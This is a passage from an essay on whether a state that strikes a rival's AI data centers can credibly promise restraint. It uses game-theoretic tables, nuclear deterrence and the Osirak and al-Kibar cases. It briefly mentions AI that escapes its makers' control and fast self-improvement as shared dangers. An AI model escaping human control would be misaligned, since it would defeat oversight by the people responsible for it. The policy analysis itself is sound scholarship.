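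In the earlier example, being believed was worth 10 units a year, or 90 in total to a patient government. If there is an even chance each year that the race ends and makes the reputation worthless, the weight the government puts on next year falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and the reputation is worth only about 8. The table compares both values with what the attacker would gain from another strike in the earlier example of a rival that takes nine months to replace its chips. The comparison holds only if the two examples use comparable units.

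| Attacker's options | Net gain from striking | Reputation worth 90 | Reputation worth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month's delay worth 10: destroy the surviving chips now | −7 | Stops | Stops |
| A month's delay worth 10: strike again after rebuilding | 47 | Stops | Strikes |
| A month's delay worth 20: destroy the surviving chips now | 11 | Stops | Strikes |
| A month's delay worth 20: strike again after rebuilding | 119 | Strikes | Strikes |

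Reputation decides only the two middle cases, and in both, expecting a final winner is enough to make the attacker strike again. If the attacker thinks the race is about to end, its reputation no longer secures its promise, even if the end is not near. If the target believes the attacker thinks this, it won't trust the promise, even when the attacker means to keep it. Frelinger and Mueller trace the danger of the race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. That expectation makes a first strike tempting and also removes a reason to stop after it.

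One reply is that sabotage could become routine. Each side would damage the other's projects in limited attacks from time to time, announce or signal that it had finished, and want the other to believe it. If an attacker needed its target's trust every year instead of once in five, being believed would be worth 50 a year, and its reputation would be worth about 41 even if the race had a 50 percent chance of ending each year. That would deter an attacker from going after the surviving chips for a gain of 11, but would not quite deter it from attacking again after the rebuilding for a gain of 47.

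Teams sabotaged each other in the tabletop exercises that MIRI reports, and its essay calls this pattern stable. But the teams mostly worked in secret, and a secret attacker makes no public promise, so it cannot build a public record of keeping one. The victim may blame an accident, and if it suspects sabotage, it cannot tell whether the sabotage has ended or become harder to detect.

Root's models also count against the reply. Repeated play made the competition less stable, as did the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Conditions for cooperation improved when he added dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or AI that escapes its makers' control. So repetition alone may not bring restraint, and the two governments may also need to fear a danger they share. Repeated play also has to be open-ended. If either side decides that the current round is the last one that matters,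 the chain-store argument applies and the reputation is worthless in that round.

Another reply is that the race may never produce a final winner. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single moment gives one state control over the rest. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the leading powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time, and add that a state briefly ahead would be unsure how long its lead would last. If leaders thought this way, they would still need one another's trust, and a reputation would keep its value. If AI systems instead improved themselves too fast for anyone to respond, as MIRI thinks possible, there would be no later dealings in which a reputation could help.

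The disagreement may not settle the matter, because a leader who is wrong about the race will still act on that belief. Mueller advises a leading state whose rival is already anxious not to exaggerate the power that AGI would bring. A state that might one day need to convince its rival that a strike is limited also has reason to avoid such exaggeration, since every speech about a race for permanent dominance gives the rival less reason to trust its promises.

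Leaders might also keep a promise to avoid punishment at home. Cebul and colleagues cite a game-theoretic model by Kydd and McManus, in which leaders suffer politically at home for breaking public assurances, and evidence from Levy and co-authors that the public penalizes leaders who promise to stay out of a conflict and then enter it. The threat of punishment would work even if the race ended soon, as long as the next election came first. But Cebul and colleagues doubt that the punishment is severe, and voters who have heard that the rival's AI threatens their lives would probably forgive a second strike.

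### Nuclear-armed targets and weaker ones

A target with nuclear weapons can make the attacker's promise of limited force more believable, whatever the attacker's record. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to give any state a reliable way to disarm a nuclear rival or block its retaliation. A conflict between nuclear powers would therefore resemble an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win even if its army is weaker. He notes that the United States has had no noticeable success in using its far larger arsenal to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

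Nuclear risk raises c, the cost of another round. Suppose nuclear war would cost the attacker 10,000 units and an ordinary strike costs 25. If the first strike carries a 0.4 percent risk of nuclear war, it costs 65, less than the 72 it gains. Once the target has put its forces on alert, a second strike might carry a 1 percent risk, bringing its cost to 125. The attacker then has reason to strike once and stop, even if it would like to destroy the new chips.

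But nuclear weapons deter some attacks better than others. Mueller thinks there must be some threshold below which a subtle or limited attack is unlikely to bring a nuclear response, though neither side can be sure where it lies. India's strikes on Pakistan seem to have stayed below it, since both countries have nuclear weapons, each operation ended within days, and India struck twice more after the first. A nuclear-armed target might therefore reasonably believe that the attacker won't invade or try to overthrow its government, and still expect more missile strikes on its data centers.

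The same target could also react more dangerously. If it thinks the attacker hit the data centers to prepare for an attack on its nuclear forces, it would need to be almost certain that no such attack was coming before it held its fire, because being caught unready would be catastrophic. Fearon considers a planned disarming strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. An attacker would do more to calm that fear by avoiding military communications and early-warning sites than by pointing to any earlier occasion when it stopped.

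A weaker target without nuclear weapons gets much less protection from c. The attacker can easily strike again once the chips are replaced, so whether it keeps its promise depends on its aims and on whether it wants to be believed in the future. Such a target has the most reason to care about the attacker's record of restraint but the least use for it, since it can do little even if it doubts the promise. Syria held its fire in 2007 mainly because it would have lost a war, whatever it thought of Israel's intentions. The record may still affect how a weak state rebuilds. If it trusts the attacker, it might rebuild openly under inspection. If it does not, it has a strong reason to hide the new computers, as Iraq hid its nuclear program.

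When a strong state strikes a weak one and then stops, observers can rule out fear as the reason, so the restraint is good evidence of limited aims. They learn little when it stops after striking a nuclear power, because almost any state would have done the same. The most useful record for reassuring a nuclear-armed rival might therefore be earlier restraint toward countries that could not hit back. In the case most people worry about, the AI race between the United States and China, neither government has ever struck the other's homeland and then stopped, so any record would have to come from elsewhere.

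### Signs the target could check

The target cannot see the attacker's aims, but it can look for facts that would make an earlier stop count for more or less.

| What to check | The record counts for more if | The record counts for less if |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped last time, and why | The same leader stopped with targets and weapons left | A predecessor stopped, or an ally or a shortage forced the decision |
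| What happened when the earlier target rebuilt | The attacker left the new site alone | The attacker returned, or nobody rebuilt |
| The reason given for this strike | One project broke a standard announced in advance | The rival's lead in AI is itself the threat |
| How the attacker's leaders describe the race | A long competition | A contest that one side will win for good |
| What the strike hit | Only the named buildings | Also power stations, air defenses or military communications |
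| Where the forces go afterward | Units go home that would need weeks to return | Bombers and missile ships stay in range |

The record in the second row is the most informative and probably the rarest. An attacker that leaves a rebuilt site alone has the same reason to strike as before and does not act on it. Osirak does not qualify because Iraq never rebuilt the reactor in the open, and al-Kibar does not because Syria did not rebuild at all. In most of these cases the attacker never faced the temptation to strike again that it would face after hitting data centers.

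The target should give more weight to signs that an expansive state would have to give up a lot to imitate. An attacker can start describing the race more calmly in a single press conference. What its leaders told their own parliament in the months before the strike is better evidence, because they were then trying to win support for the risk. An attacker also gives up more by sending home supply ships, or by canceling an order for the missiles that a second campaign would need, than by sending home bombers.

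An attacker whose own data centers are exposed also has something to lose. Mueller notes that a state can reassure its rivals by being vulnerable to punishment, provided they can hurt it enough to matter. Whether exposed data centers reassure a rival depends on the attacker's place in the AI race. A state that is behind might gladly lose its own smaller data centers to destroy the leader's, which Mueller compares to giving up a rook to take a queen. To reassure the leader, it would have to expose something other than its AI industry, such as its trade.

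Trade could also let the target keep testing whether the attacker's aims are limited after the bombing ends. Mueller suggests that promised rewards work best when the benefits are ongoing and depend on good behavior. An attacker that said it objected only to one dangerous project could let the target import chips for monitored hospitals, banks and universities. Each delivery would work against an attacker that secretly wanted to cripple the whole program, because those chips might later train the model it feared. If deliveries stopped, the target would have some warning before the next strike and could start moving its remaining chips.
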